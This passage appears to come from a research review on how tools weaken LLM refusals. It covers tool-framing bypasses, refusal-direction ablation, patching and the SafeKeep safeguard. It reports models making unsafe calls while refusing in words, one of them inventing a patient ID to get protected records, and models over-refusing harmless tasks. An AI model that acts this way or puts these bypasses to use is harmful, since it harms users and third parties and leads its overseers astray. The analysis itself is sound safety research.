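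Reporting only the 30 prompts that were refused in chat but not with tools would be a mistake. Gupta and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools. The equivalent here is 30 out of 120, or 25%, which sounds much worse than a fall of 10 points. Models can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If the tool had no effect and 20 prompts changed in each direction by chance, this measure would still be 17%. Running the no-tool condition twice would show how many outcomes change by chance.

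The calculation also assumes that the 200 prompts are independent. If they were ten requests in twenty wordings each, the result would be much less certain, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Gupta and colleagues account for this by grouping related prompts when they calculate their intervals. Adjusting the intervals can't fix a confounded comparison, though. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports highly significant results on McNemar's test, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in refusals, but the fall could still be due to the tool, the rewritten request, or both.

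## Refusals when a tool is visible but has returned nothing

The comparisons of chatbots with agents described above changed several things at once, but Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven changed them in stages. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests, starting in plain chat and ending with tools and an instruction to use them. In two conditions in between, the model could see the tools, but the user's message asked for an answer in prose. The main scores are based on the model's first reply, before any tool had returned a result.

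### Five conditions between chat and action

The requests come from *AgentHarm* and describe tasks for an agent. In one, the user asks the model to book a hotel in Newcastle and tell clients to meet there for a drug handoff. The wording of the request stayed the same throughout. The researchers changed the system prompt, the tools and a closing sentence that they added to the user's message:

| Condition | System prompt | Tools visible | Closing sentence asks for | Scoring |
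|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | "You are a helpful assistant" | no | prose | judge model |
| Agent prompt only | full agent prompt | no | prose | judge model |
| Tools visible, short prompt | shortened agent prompt | yes | prose | program that looks for calls |
| Tools visible, full prompt | full agent prompt | yes | prose | program that looks for calls |
| Order to act | full agent prompt | yes | tool calls | program that looks for calls |

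The full agent prompt tells the model that it is an autonomous assistant in a live environment and accomplishes tasks through its tools. It also says to call a suitable tool rather than describe the steps, and to use its own judgment about which requests to carry out. The shortened version omits only the sentence about calling a tool. The visible tools were seven general ones, such as email, web search and money transfers, plus the functions AgentHarm provides for the task.

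The table gives the refusal rates:

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible, short prompt | Tools visible, full prompt | Order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
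| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt alone had little effect on refusal rates. Ministral's and Llama 70B's rates each rose by about 8 percentage points, and no model's rate fell by more than 2.4 points.

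Refusal rates fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. With the full agent prompt, this drop made up 35% to 88% of the total fall between plain chat and the order to act. With the shortened prompt, it made up 23% to 62%. These shares depend heavily on how much further refusals fell after the order to act. With the full prompt and visible tools, the refusal rates of Qwen3 32B and Llama 70B each fell by about 25 percentage points. That was 35% of the total fall for Qwen and 88% for Llama, because the order to act then lowered Qwen's rate by another 43 points and Llama's by fewer than 4.

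Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. It refused 94.1% of the time in plain chat and 96.3% with the agent prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the tools visible, it refused 55.1% of the time under the shortened prompt and 39.5% under the full one, so a single sentence about calling tools lowered the rate by almost 16 points. When the closing sentence asked for tool calls instead of prose, the rate fell to 9.6%.

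Llama's chat template may have contributed, because Meta's default version adds its own instruction to respond with a function call. If the researchers used it, both Llama models were told to call a tool even under the shortened prompt. But the template can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI's format for gpt-oss has no such instruction, and gpt-oss 20B still fell from 99.8% in plain chat to 88.9% with the tools visible and the shortened prompt.

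A smaller test used the same system prompt in chat and with tools. In 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to send someone private information about a third party, which the system prompt prohibited. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests when it had to answer in prose and 0.4% when it had to use a communication tool. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%, and gpt-oss showed no clear change. The test had no condition in which the model saw the tool but had to answer in prose, so we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals came from seeing the tool.

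### What counted as a refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they scored the conditions with tools differently from those without. In the two conditions without tools, they used a judge model to identify refusals and keyword rules to sort them by reason, then left out those that cited only a lack of tools. Such refusals made up 5.2% of Gemma 4 12B's replies in plain chat and are not included in its 93.5% refusal rate.

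In the three conditions with tools, a program counted a reply as compliance if it called any function that AgentHarm lists for the task, and as a refusal if it didn't. A model that wrote out a full plan for the crime but called no functions would have counted as refusing.

So the lower refusal rates with tools visible must come from the models making calls, not from softer answers. Llama 3.1 8B called one of the task's functions in about 45% of its replies under the shortened prompt and 60% under the full one, even though the user's message ended with a request for prose. The scores don't measure whether the visible tools also made the model's prose more compliant. If so, the true refusal rates were lower than the table shows.

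It is less clear that the models were disobeying. The full agent prompt asked for tool calls, so a model that made one was following the developer's instruction over the user's closing sentence. The shortened prompt removed most of this conflict, but the user's message was still ambiguous, because the request described an action and only the closing sentence asked for prose.

The plain-chat baseline also probably includes some refusals that happened because the model had no way to send an email or search for a hotel, though it didn't say so. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one on the same topic. In plain chat, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless tasks, again excluding replies that cited only a lack of tools. Llama 70B refused 66% of them when given the agent prompt but no tools. In the original tests for *AgentHarm*, which supplied the tools, older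 models almost never refused the harmless tasks.

This doubt is greatest for the Llama models. In plain chat, 65% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests were refusals that gave no reason. Its refusal rate could have fallen from 94.1% partly because the model had gained the means to do the task, rather than because it had become less cautious.

The first call may also overstate how far a model would go. Many AgentHarm tasks take several steps, and an early step may be harmless in itself, like the hotel search in the Newcastle request. To check this, the researchers used a larger set of requests and let the models continue through whole tasks with AgentHarm's simulated tools. The share of runs that ended in a refusal differed from the first-reply refusal rate by 6.3 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose refusal rate had fallen the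 most, often started a harmful task and then stopped. It refused 7.5% of these requests in its first reply and ended 31.6% of the full runs with a refusal.

A model can refuse in words and call a tool in the same reply. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. When the models called the tool, they also refused in words 33.6% of the time. The two scoring methods would disagree about these replies. Applying both methods to every reply in all five conditions would have shown how much this disagreement affects the KU Leuven results.

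These problems leave the size of the fall in refusals uncertain, especially for Llama, but models did call tools for harmful tasks when the user had asked for prose.

### Models that examine images

Takehi and colleagues, at MIT and Nvidia, tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools enabled, on about 7,900 harmful requests from three existing collections. A request might combine a picture of a pickpocket at work with a question about how to do the same. The tools let the models zoom in, label objects, read text in the image and run code. In both conditions, a judge model scored the final answer by the same rule. A refusal passed, as did a reply that recognized the risk and gave a suitable warning. Anything else counted as a refusal failure.

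With tools enabled, the failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and every model did worse on all three collections. The rate went from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. A separate test compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own version of it that has built-in image tools. The rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the effect isn't specific to the scaffold the researchers built.

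In one collection of 2,241 requests, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 252 only when it had tools and on 107 only when it had none. Some of these differences are probably random variation between runs, but tools may also have made the model safer on some requests, perhaps because it looked more closely and noticed the danger.

However, these models could also use the tools, and were told to. The main system prompt told them to use a tool to research what they needed to find out, and the shorter alternative said "Use tools to answer." The researchers compared long and short prompts and found that tools mattered more than the prompt's structure, but they still changed the tools and the instruction to use them together. The judge also read answers that the models wrote after tool results had come back, while the KU Leuven researchers scored an earlier stage.

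### Seeing a tool or calling it

The more specific tests by Takehi and colleagues suggest that calling a tool is what weakens refusals. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were almost absent when it made no call and grew steadily more common with one call, two calls, and three or more. If seeing a tool were enough to weaken a refusal, more failures should presumably have appeared in the runs without calls. The fake zoom tool, which returned the original image, also did about as much harm as the real one.

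The paper attributes the failures to tool results piling up and making the harmful request less prominent in the model's input. It tested this by repeating the question and the image just before the final answer, and failures fell by 7.6%. But the test also discarded the model's first answer and asked for another with tool calls blocked, and this second chance to refuse could have reduced failures by itself.

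Selection could produce the same pattern even if tool calls did not weaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests without tools, and merely seeing the tools makes it willing to answer 10 of them. It refuses the other 90 immediately, without calling a tool. Before answering the 10, it zooms in on the picture, as the system prompt instructs. The failure rate is then 0 out of 90 without a call and 10 out of 10 with one, although the model became willing to answer before it made any call. The rise in failures with the number of calls could have a similar cause, if the model also inspects the picture more times when a request's harm is harder to recognize.

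There is good evidence that a model's decision to call a tool already depends on what the user wants. When Nawal and colleagues asked seven models to summarize a linked page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time. When the same link came with a harmful request, they called it 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, called it for 93% to 99% of the harmless requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones.

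The fake zoom tool doesn't avoid the selection problem. With either version, the model saw a tool, was told to use it, called it and received an image. If any of these caused the failures, the failure rates would match.

A model can also give harmful answers without calling the tool. Nawal and colleagues used the same judge for replies with and without a call. Six of their seven models gave harmful replies without a call to at most 12% of requests. The seventh, Mistral 7B, seldom called the tool but gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to 59.5% of requests. The researchers didn't report how often the models gave harmful answers with the tool removed, so Mistral might have answered these requests anyway. That seems quite likely, since Gupta and colleagues found that it refused only 44% of a different set of harmful requests in plain chat.

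Clearer evidence that an unused tool can change a reply comes from harmless questions, such as the anemometer example from Paturi and colleagues. The KU Leuven experiment can't settle whether this also happens with harmful requests, because its program would have missed any effect that appeared only in prose. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that activity inside the models had already shifted when the tools became visible, which is some reason to think that a change comes before the tool call.

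Forcing a model to call a tool rules out selection, because the model doesn't choose whether to make the call. *AgentHarm* reports that refusals became less common in most of the models that allowed forced calls. The judge read all the messages in a run, so it could still count a refusal that came after the forced call. But a forced call also prevents the model from opening with a refusal, and may suggest to it that it has already agreed. A call that the model chooses to make might have a smaller effect.

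Researchers could separate the effect of visible tools from the effect of being able to call them by running each harmful request with no tools, with tools visible but calls blocked, and with calls allowed. They would need requests that a model can answer in words, the same system prompt throughout, and a judge that reads both the prose and any calls. If the model gave more harmful answers with blocked tools than with no tools, the increase would be due to the tools being visible. Any further increase when calls were allowed would be due to the model being able to use them. On Anthropic's API, setting tool choice to "none" could provide the blocked condition, since it appears to leave the tool definitions in the model's input.

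## What changes inside the model

Two broad explanations are possible when a model stops refusing a harmful request because it has tools. Its internal activity may no longer distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it may still distinguish them but no longer lead to a refusal. The reply looks the same either way, but researchers can look for the difference in open models by recording the numbers the model computes before it replies.

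Three papers from 2026, all building on a method from 2024, examined what changes inside the model when tools are enabled and reached conclusions that seem to differ. Pan, Yang and colleagues, in *Tool Specifications Matter*, attribute the weakening of the signal behind refusals to the JSON format of tool definitions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that harmful requests remain easy to distinguish from harmless ones inside the model, but that a refusal requires a stronger signal. Gupta and colleagues restored the weakened signal and found that most unsafe calls still went ahead in four of five models.

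### Refusal directions and AUROC

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, several thousand numbers, called activations, represent the token. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space where some directions correspond to features of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

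r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ(harmful) is the average of the activations over the harmful instructions, and r is the refusal direction. The calculation gives a candidate direction for every layer at each of the last few tokens, so the researchers kept the one that controlled refusals best in further tests. Removing this direction from a model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

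The direction can also be used to score a new request. The score is the projection of the request's activations, h, onto the direction:

s = h · r / ‖r‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A high score means the activations lie far toward the harmful side.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1.0 means they separate them perfectly.

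Suppose a model had only two activations, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new harmful request with activations (5, 5) scores (5 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 7. Suppose two more harmful requests score 5 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0.4. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the model refuses any request that scores above 4, it refuses two of the three harmful requests.

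Adding a tool could lower this to one refusal in at least three ways:

| Change | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Refuses above | Harmful requests refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 0.4 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.89 |
| All scores fall by 2 | 5, 3, 0 | 1, −1, −1.6 | 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 2.6 | 4.4, 2.4, −0.6 | 3, 1, 0.4 | 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.56 |
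| The threshold rises | 7, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 0.4 | 6 | 1 of 3 | 0.89 |

AUROC depends only on how the requests rank, so it stays the same if all scores drop equally or the threshold changes. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean a model will refuse.

### The format of tool definitions

Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from a collection of tool-use tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless request with as few changes as possible. They calculated a refusal direction from 280 of these pairs in plain chat. They then used it to score the other 120 pairs while adding the parts of an agent's input one at a time. The table gives the AUROC at each step, followed by three variations:

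| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| + description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| + instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| + tool definitions in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, with definitions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, with nonsense words in the JSON | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
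| Plain chat, padded to the agent's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool definitions caused the largest drop in AUROC in every model. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measured it from plain chat, so it includes the effects of the role and the instructions. Adding the definitions to the role and instructions lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 on average. The definitions were always added last, so the experiment can't show what effect they would have without the other parts. Prompt length explains little of the drop, because padding the chat with harmless role descriptions lowered the AUROC by at most 0.034.

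The researchers tested the effect of format by rewriting each definition as a line such as "get_weather(city, unit)" followed by short descriptions. This removed the brackets, data types and markers for required items, but kept the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The simpler format recovered about half of the total loss for Qwen and over three quarters for the other two models. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the JSON made little difference. With 120 requests of each kind, an AUROC near 0.74 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The small changes from the nonsense words could therefore be noise, but Llama's recovery to 0.885 is very unlikely to be.

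Rewriting the JSON definitions as plain text may also have removed an instruction to call a function. Llama's chat template adds that instruction when definitions are supplied in the usual tools field. If the researchers put the plain-text definitions elsewhere, the instruction would have been missing, and its absence would account for part of the recovery.

Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests in plain chat and 3% with the full agent input. Pan and colleagues don't report its refusal rate when the only change was to put the definitions in plain text, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

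The researchers intervened on the model's activations. They averaged the difference between the activations with JSON and with plain text, and called the result the schema direction. It pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer for harmful requests, but only in the earlier layers for harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues then subtracted the schema direction while Llama replied to harmful requests with the JSON definitions in place. At moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. The remaining 7.5% of replies were unusable. At twice that strength, 77.5% were unusable and 20% were refusals. This is decent evidence that the change in activations contributes to the harmful calls. It would be stronger if they had also reported two controls, subtracting a random direction of the same size and testing on harmless requests.

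### Why JSON might matter

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs JSON definitions with action, so the format becomes a cue to act. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the general idea, but not for the part about definitions.

Researchers studied harmless coding requests in which a single verb determined whether Qwen3 8B called a tool. For example, asking it to "write" a function usually led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function usually led to an answer in prose. From 300 pairs of such requests, they calculated a direction associated with calling a tool. On a separate test set, adding this direction made the model call a tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests. The same direction also worked for web searches, database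 queries and email.

Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what made the model call tools. Without the instructions for formatting a tool call, the model almost never made one. With only those instructions, it called a tool nearly every time, whatever verb the request used. The tool definitions made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. When a request was unrelated to the tools, the model made no calls.

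In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the formatting instructions were the strongest cue to call a tool, while Pan and colleagues found that the tool definitions caused most of the weakening in the refusal signal. Both results can be right because a tendency to call tools is different from a weaker separation of harmful and harmless requests. Gong and colleagues didn't test harmful requests or compare the direction they found with a refusal direction, so nobody has yet shown that one effect causes the other.

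### SafeKeep

Pan and colleagues used their finding to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before an agent acts, the same model receives the request with the tool definitions in plain text and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it judges the request safe, the agent receives it with the usual JSON definitions. Otherwise, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal.

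Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. Some of this increase comes from asking the model to judge the request first. A version that did this but kept the JSON definitions reached 45.0%, so the plain text accounts for a little over half of the increase.

The safeguard also has a cost on harmless tasks. AgentHarm has equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, so we can work out the share of harmless ones that each model handled correctly from its overall accuracy:

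| Model | Harmful tasks refused: no judge | JSON judge | Plain-text judge | Harmless tasks handled correctly: no judge | JSON judge | Plain-text judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 6% | 72% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 37% | 73% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 71% | 80% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39% | 66% | 57% | 94% | 57% | 87% |

On average, SafeKeep lowered correct handling of harmless tasks from about 98% to 89%. A developer whose users seldom ask for anything harmful might well find that too large a drop. SafeKeep also adds a call to the model for every request, and Pan and colleagues give no figures for the delay.

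GPT-5.4 mini is an exception because JSON didn't simply suppress its refusals. It refused more harmful tasks when it judged them with the JSON definitions, but it also mishandled 43% of the harmless ones. Plain text lowered its refusal rate and made its judgments more accurate.

SafeKeep's success doesn't confirm the explanation based on activations. SafeKeep gives the agent an explicit question about safety, which agents don't normally receive, and Pan and colleagues had no access to the activations of the two commercial models.

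### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven found that refusals fell in their eight open models as soon as tools were visible. For most of their internal analysis, they compared the two ends of their scale, plain chat and an instruction to use tools. They calculated a direction from harmful and harmless AgentHarm requests in each condition, then tested each direction in both conditions.

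| Model | Chat direction: on chat | On tool prompts | Tool direction: on chat | On tool prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.941 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.923 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.940 | 0.887 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.839 | 0.890 |
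| Gemma 4 31B | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.735 |

A direction in the activations from plain chat still separated harmful from harmless requests when the model had tools, with AUROCs from 0.758 to 0.913. The activations therefore still contained information about whether a request was harmful, though it was somewhat harder to read with the chat direction. The chat direction differed from the one computed with tools, with a cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.71 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

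The researchers then compared how often a model refused requests with the same harm score with tools and in chat. With tools, the refusal rate rose fairly sharply once the score passed a certain point, while in chat the models refused almost regardless of the score. The threshold, defined as the score at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools in all eight models. Refusal rates differed most for the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

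The size of this gap is uncertain for three reasons. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold lies below the scores of all the harmful requests, so it is low but its exact value is unknown. Some refusals in plain chat may also happen because the model lacks the necessary tools rather than because it is cautious, and these would be most noticeable among requests with low harm scores, where the gap is largest. Finally, the researchers scored the two conditions by different methods.

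The harm scores also fell. In the seven models other than gpt-oss, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower with tools than in chat. But the shift along the harm direction was unexceptional, ranking between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions. Tools and the instruction to use them changed the activations broadly, and the fall in harm scores was part of that change.

To test whether the same parts of the network were active in both conditions, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the harm score. They picked the neurons that mattered more in chat and those that mattered more with tools, then disabled each group by setting its neurons to their average values on harmless requests. In the same seven models, disabling at least 800 chat neurons lowered the chat harm score more than disabling the same number of tool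 neurons. The reverse held for the harm score with tools. Disabling matched random neurons had less effect than disabling a condition's own neurons.

This suggests that a model works out harmfulness partly with different neurons when it has tools. But the experiment measured the harm score, not whether the model refused. The pattern was also inconsistent for attention heads, which move information between tokens, and for gpt-oss, which activates only part of its network for each token. In separate tests, refusals with tools were generally easier to break than refusals in chat.

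A smaller analysis suggests that much of the internal change happens when tools are visible but the model hasn't been ordered to use them, a case the threshold result doesn't cover. A refusal direction calculated in that condition predicted refusals under the order to act with an AUROC of 0.78 to 1.00, and the reverse prediction worked about as well. Making tools visible also moved average activations most of the way to where they were under the order.

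### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weaker refusal signal causes unsafe calls. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, with five tools for each area. Every request has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. A fixed rule for each tool flags unsafe calls, such as those that request protected health information or skip a required approval.

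With tools enabled, 10% to 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls, depending on the model. Pressure raised this share from 52% to 66% for Qwen3 14B and from 29% to 35% for Mistral 7B, but made little difference for the other three models. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of this share. Qwen3 14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R 7B refused 67%, but Qwen's refusals were about five times as likely to turn into unsafe calls.

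Some replies contained both a refusal and the tool call needed to carry out the refused request. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B to "quietly pull" a patient's record, it refused, citing patient privacy, and requested the patient's ID. In the same reply, it called the record tool with an invented ID to request the protected information.

The researchers calculated a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts. On harmful requests, average scores along this direction fell significantly with tools enabled in every model except Llama 3.1 70B. In all five models, a low score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. These AUROC values measure how well the score separates harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from harmful requests that didn't, so they aren't comparable with the figures in the other two papers.

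Next, the researchers ran the requests with tools again and reset each score to its value in chat, a technique called activation patching.

| Model | Chat refusals that became unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
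| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Patching reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma. Most reversals came from the model making no call at all. When the patched models made a call, it was still unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than which call it makes.

The result for Llama is weaker evidence than it appears. Llama's average score hadn't fallen, so there was little for patching to restore. Its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was also 29% in the main test but 61% in the patching test, so comparisons between the two tests are unreliable.

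A more serious problem is that several of these directions may not be refusal directions. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less and leave its answers to ordinary requests almost unchanged. Only Command R's direction passed the check on ordinary requests. Removing Qwen's direction raised the model's refusal rate on harmful chat requests from 78% to 94%, and removing Gemma's made much of the model's output unreadable. Command R is therefore the best test of the idea. Patching reversed 34% of its unsafe calls, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 20% to 49%.

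Pushing the scores up slightly cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its tool use on harmless ones. But in Mistral and Llama, a push large enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

Pan and colleagues report a degraded refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues report that harm remains readable. Their disagreement is partly about names, because they describe much the same measurement. Both groups subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, but the first calls the result a refusal direction and the second calls it a harm direction.

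The two studies' numbers for the same models are also fairly close. With a direction from plain chat, Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.740 in Pan and colleagues' study and from 0.947 to 0.809 in Rodríguez and colleagues' study. Qwen3 8B's fell from 0.901 to 0.786 and from 0.943 to 0.896, respectively. Pan and colleagues emphasize the fall, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize that the result is still far above chance. Pan's falls may be steeper because the harmless requests in that study differ from the harmful ones by as few words as possible, which should make them harder to separate.

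Both groups also found that some of Llama's loss came from the direction changing. Recalculating the direction from prompts with tools raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.834 in Pan's data and from 0.809 to 0.892 in Rodríguez's.

Something like a higher threshold also seems necessary to explain Pan's results. With the full agent input, Llama still scored the harmful request higher in 74% of pairs, yet it refused only 3% of harmful requests. Poorer ranking alone can't explain so few refusals. Either the scores of harmful requests had fallen below the point at which the model refuses, or that point had risen, or both.

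The patching results also fit this explanation, because if a model needs a higher score to refuse when it has tools, resetting the score to its chat level won't restore most refusals. But patching would also fail if refusal depends on more than one direction, and there is good evidence that it does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal differ. Refusals for safety reasons were more similar to one another than to refusals that cite a lack of ability. A direction calculated from harmful requests might therefore not capture the refusal when a model with a weather tool said it could only provide weather information.

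It is also unclear how closely harm and refusal are linked inside a model. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned just before the reply. They used the harm direction as a substitute because the models refused too consistently in chat for the researchers to calculate a separate refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in gpt-oss, with harm measured earlier, at the user's instruction. The strength of the link may depend on where in the input researchers measure it.

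Pan and colleagues conclude that JSON moves harmful requests specifically away from refusal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues found a general shift that was no larger along the harm direction than along a typical random one. These findings conflict, but the studies made different comparisons, since Pan's models had tool definitions in both formats and Rodríguez's had none in chat. Repeating the threshold analysis with plain-text definitions would help resolve this. If the format is the main cause, the threshold should move back toward its level in chat.

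### Limits of the evidence

The three main papers measured activations only in open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The most capable commercial models are closed to outside researchers, so we don't know whether the same changes happen in them. SafeKeep's results on Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini show only that the format of definitions can affect these models' answers.

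Reasoning was also mostly off, because Rodríguez and colleagues disabled it where they could, as did Gupta and colleagues. A model that writes out its reasoning before it replies has more chances to recognize that a request is harmful, or to justify complying with it, and activations recorded before it writes its first word can't capture either.

The measurements also apply to the start of a conversation, when agents may be least safe. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests after different numbers of ordinary tasks, with the tools defined throughout. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely 5.7% of the time when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after twenty. All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points, and their activations moved toward those associated with safe behavior. A tool definition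 may therefore have a much larger effect at the first message than later in a session.

None of the three main papers identifies which stage of training causes the change. Pan plausibly suggests that training on tool use is responsible, and Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on harmless web tasks, its refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 31.75% to 7.94%, and the share it carried out rose from 23.81% to 61.90%. Qwen2.5 7B also carried out more harmful web tasks after this training, but its refusal rate rose from 3.17% to 12.70%, perhaps because it had previously often failed at tasks without refusing them.

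Hahm and colleagues tested their models as agents both before and after the extra training, so their results don't isolate the effect of tool definitions. To find when that effect begins during training, researchers would need to run the same requests, with and without the definitions, on copies of one model saved at successive stages.

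## Ordinary questions that need no tool

Harmless questions show more clearly than harmful requests whether an unused tool changes what a model writes. Each question has a correct answer, and researchers can check that the model gives it when no tool is present. Paturi and colleagues, who reported the anemometer reply, ran such a test in September 2026.

### The same question with and without a tool

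They wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten domains, and gave each domain one tool. The first question in a pair needs the tool. The second is on the same subject, but the model should already know the answer, and the tool isn't meant to supply it. In one weather pair, the first question is about the current weather in Paris, and the second is about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. In a geography pair, the first is about the current population of Nagpur, and the second is about the capital of Australia.

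Six models answered the second question in three conditions: with no tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available just after answering the first question in the same conversation. In a fourth condition, they answered the first question with the tool available. They received no instruction to use or avoid the tool. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each final reply contained the correct answer.

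The table gives the results for the questions that need no tool:

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, after an earlier tool question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
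| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% |
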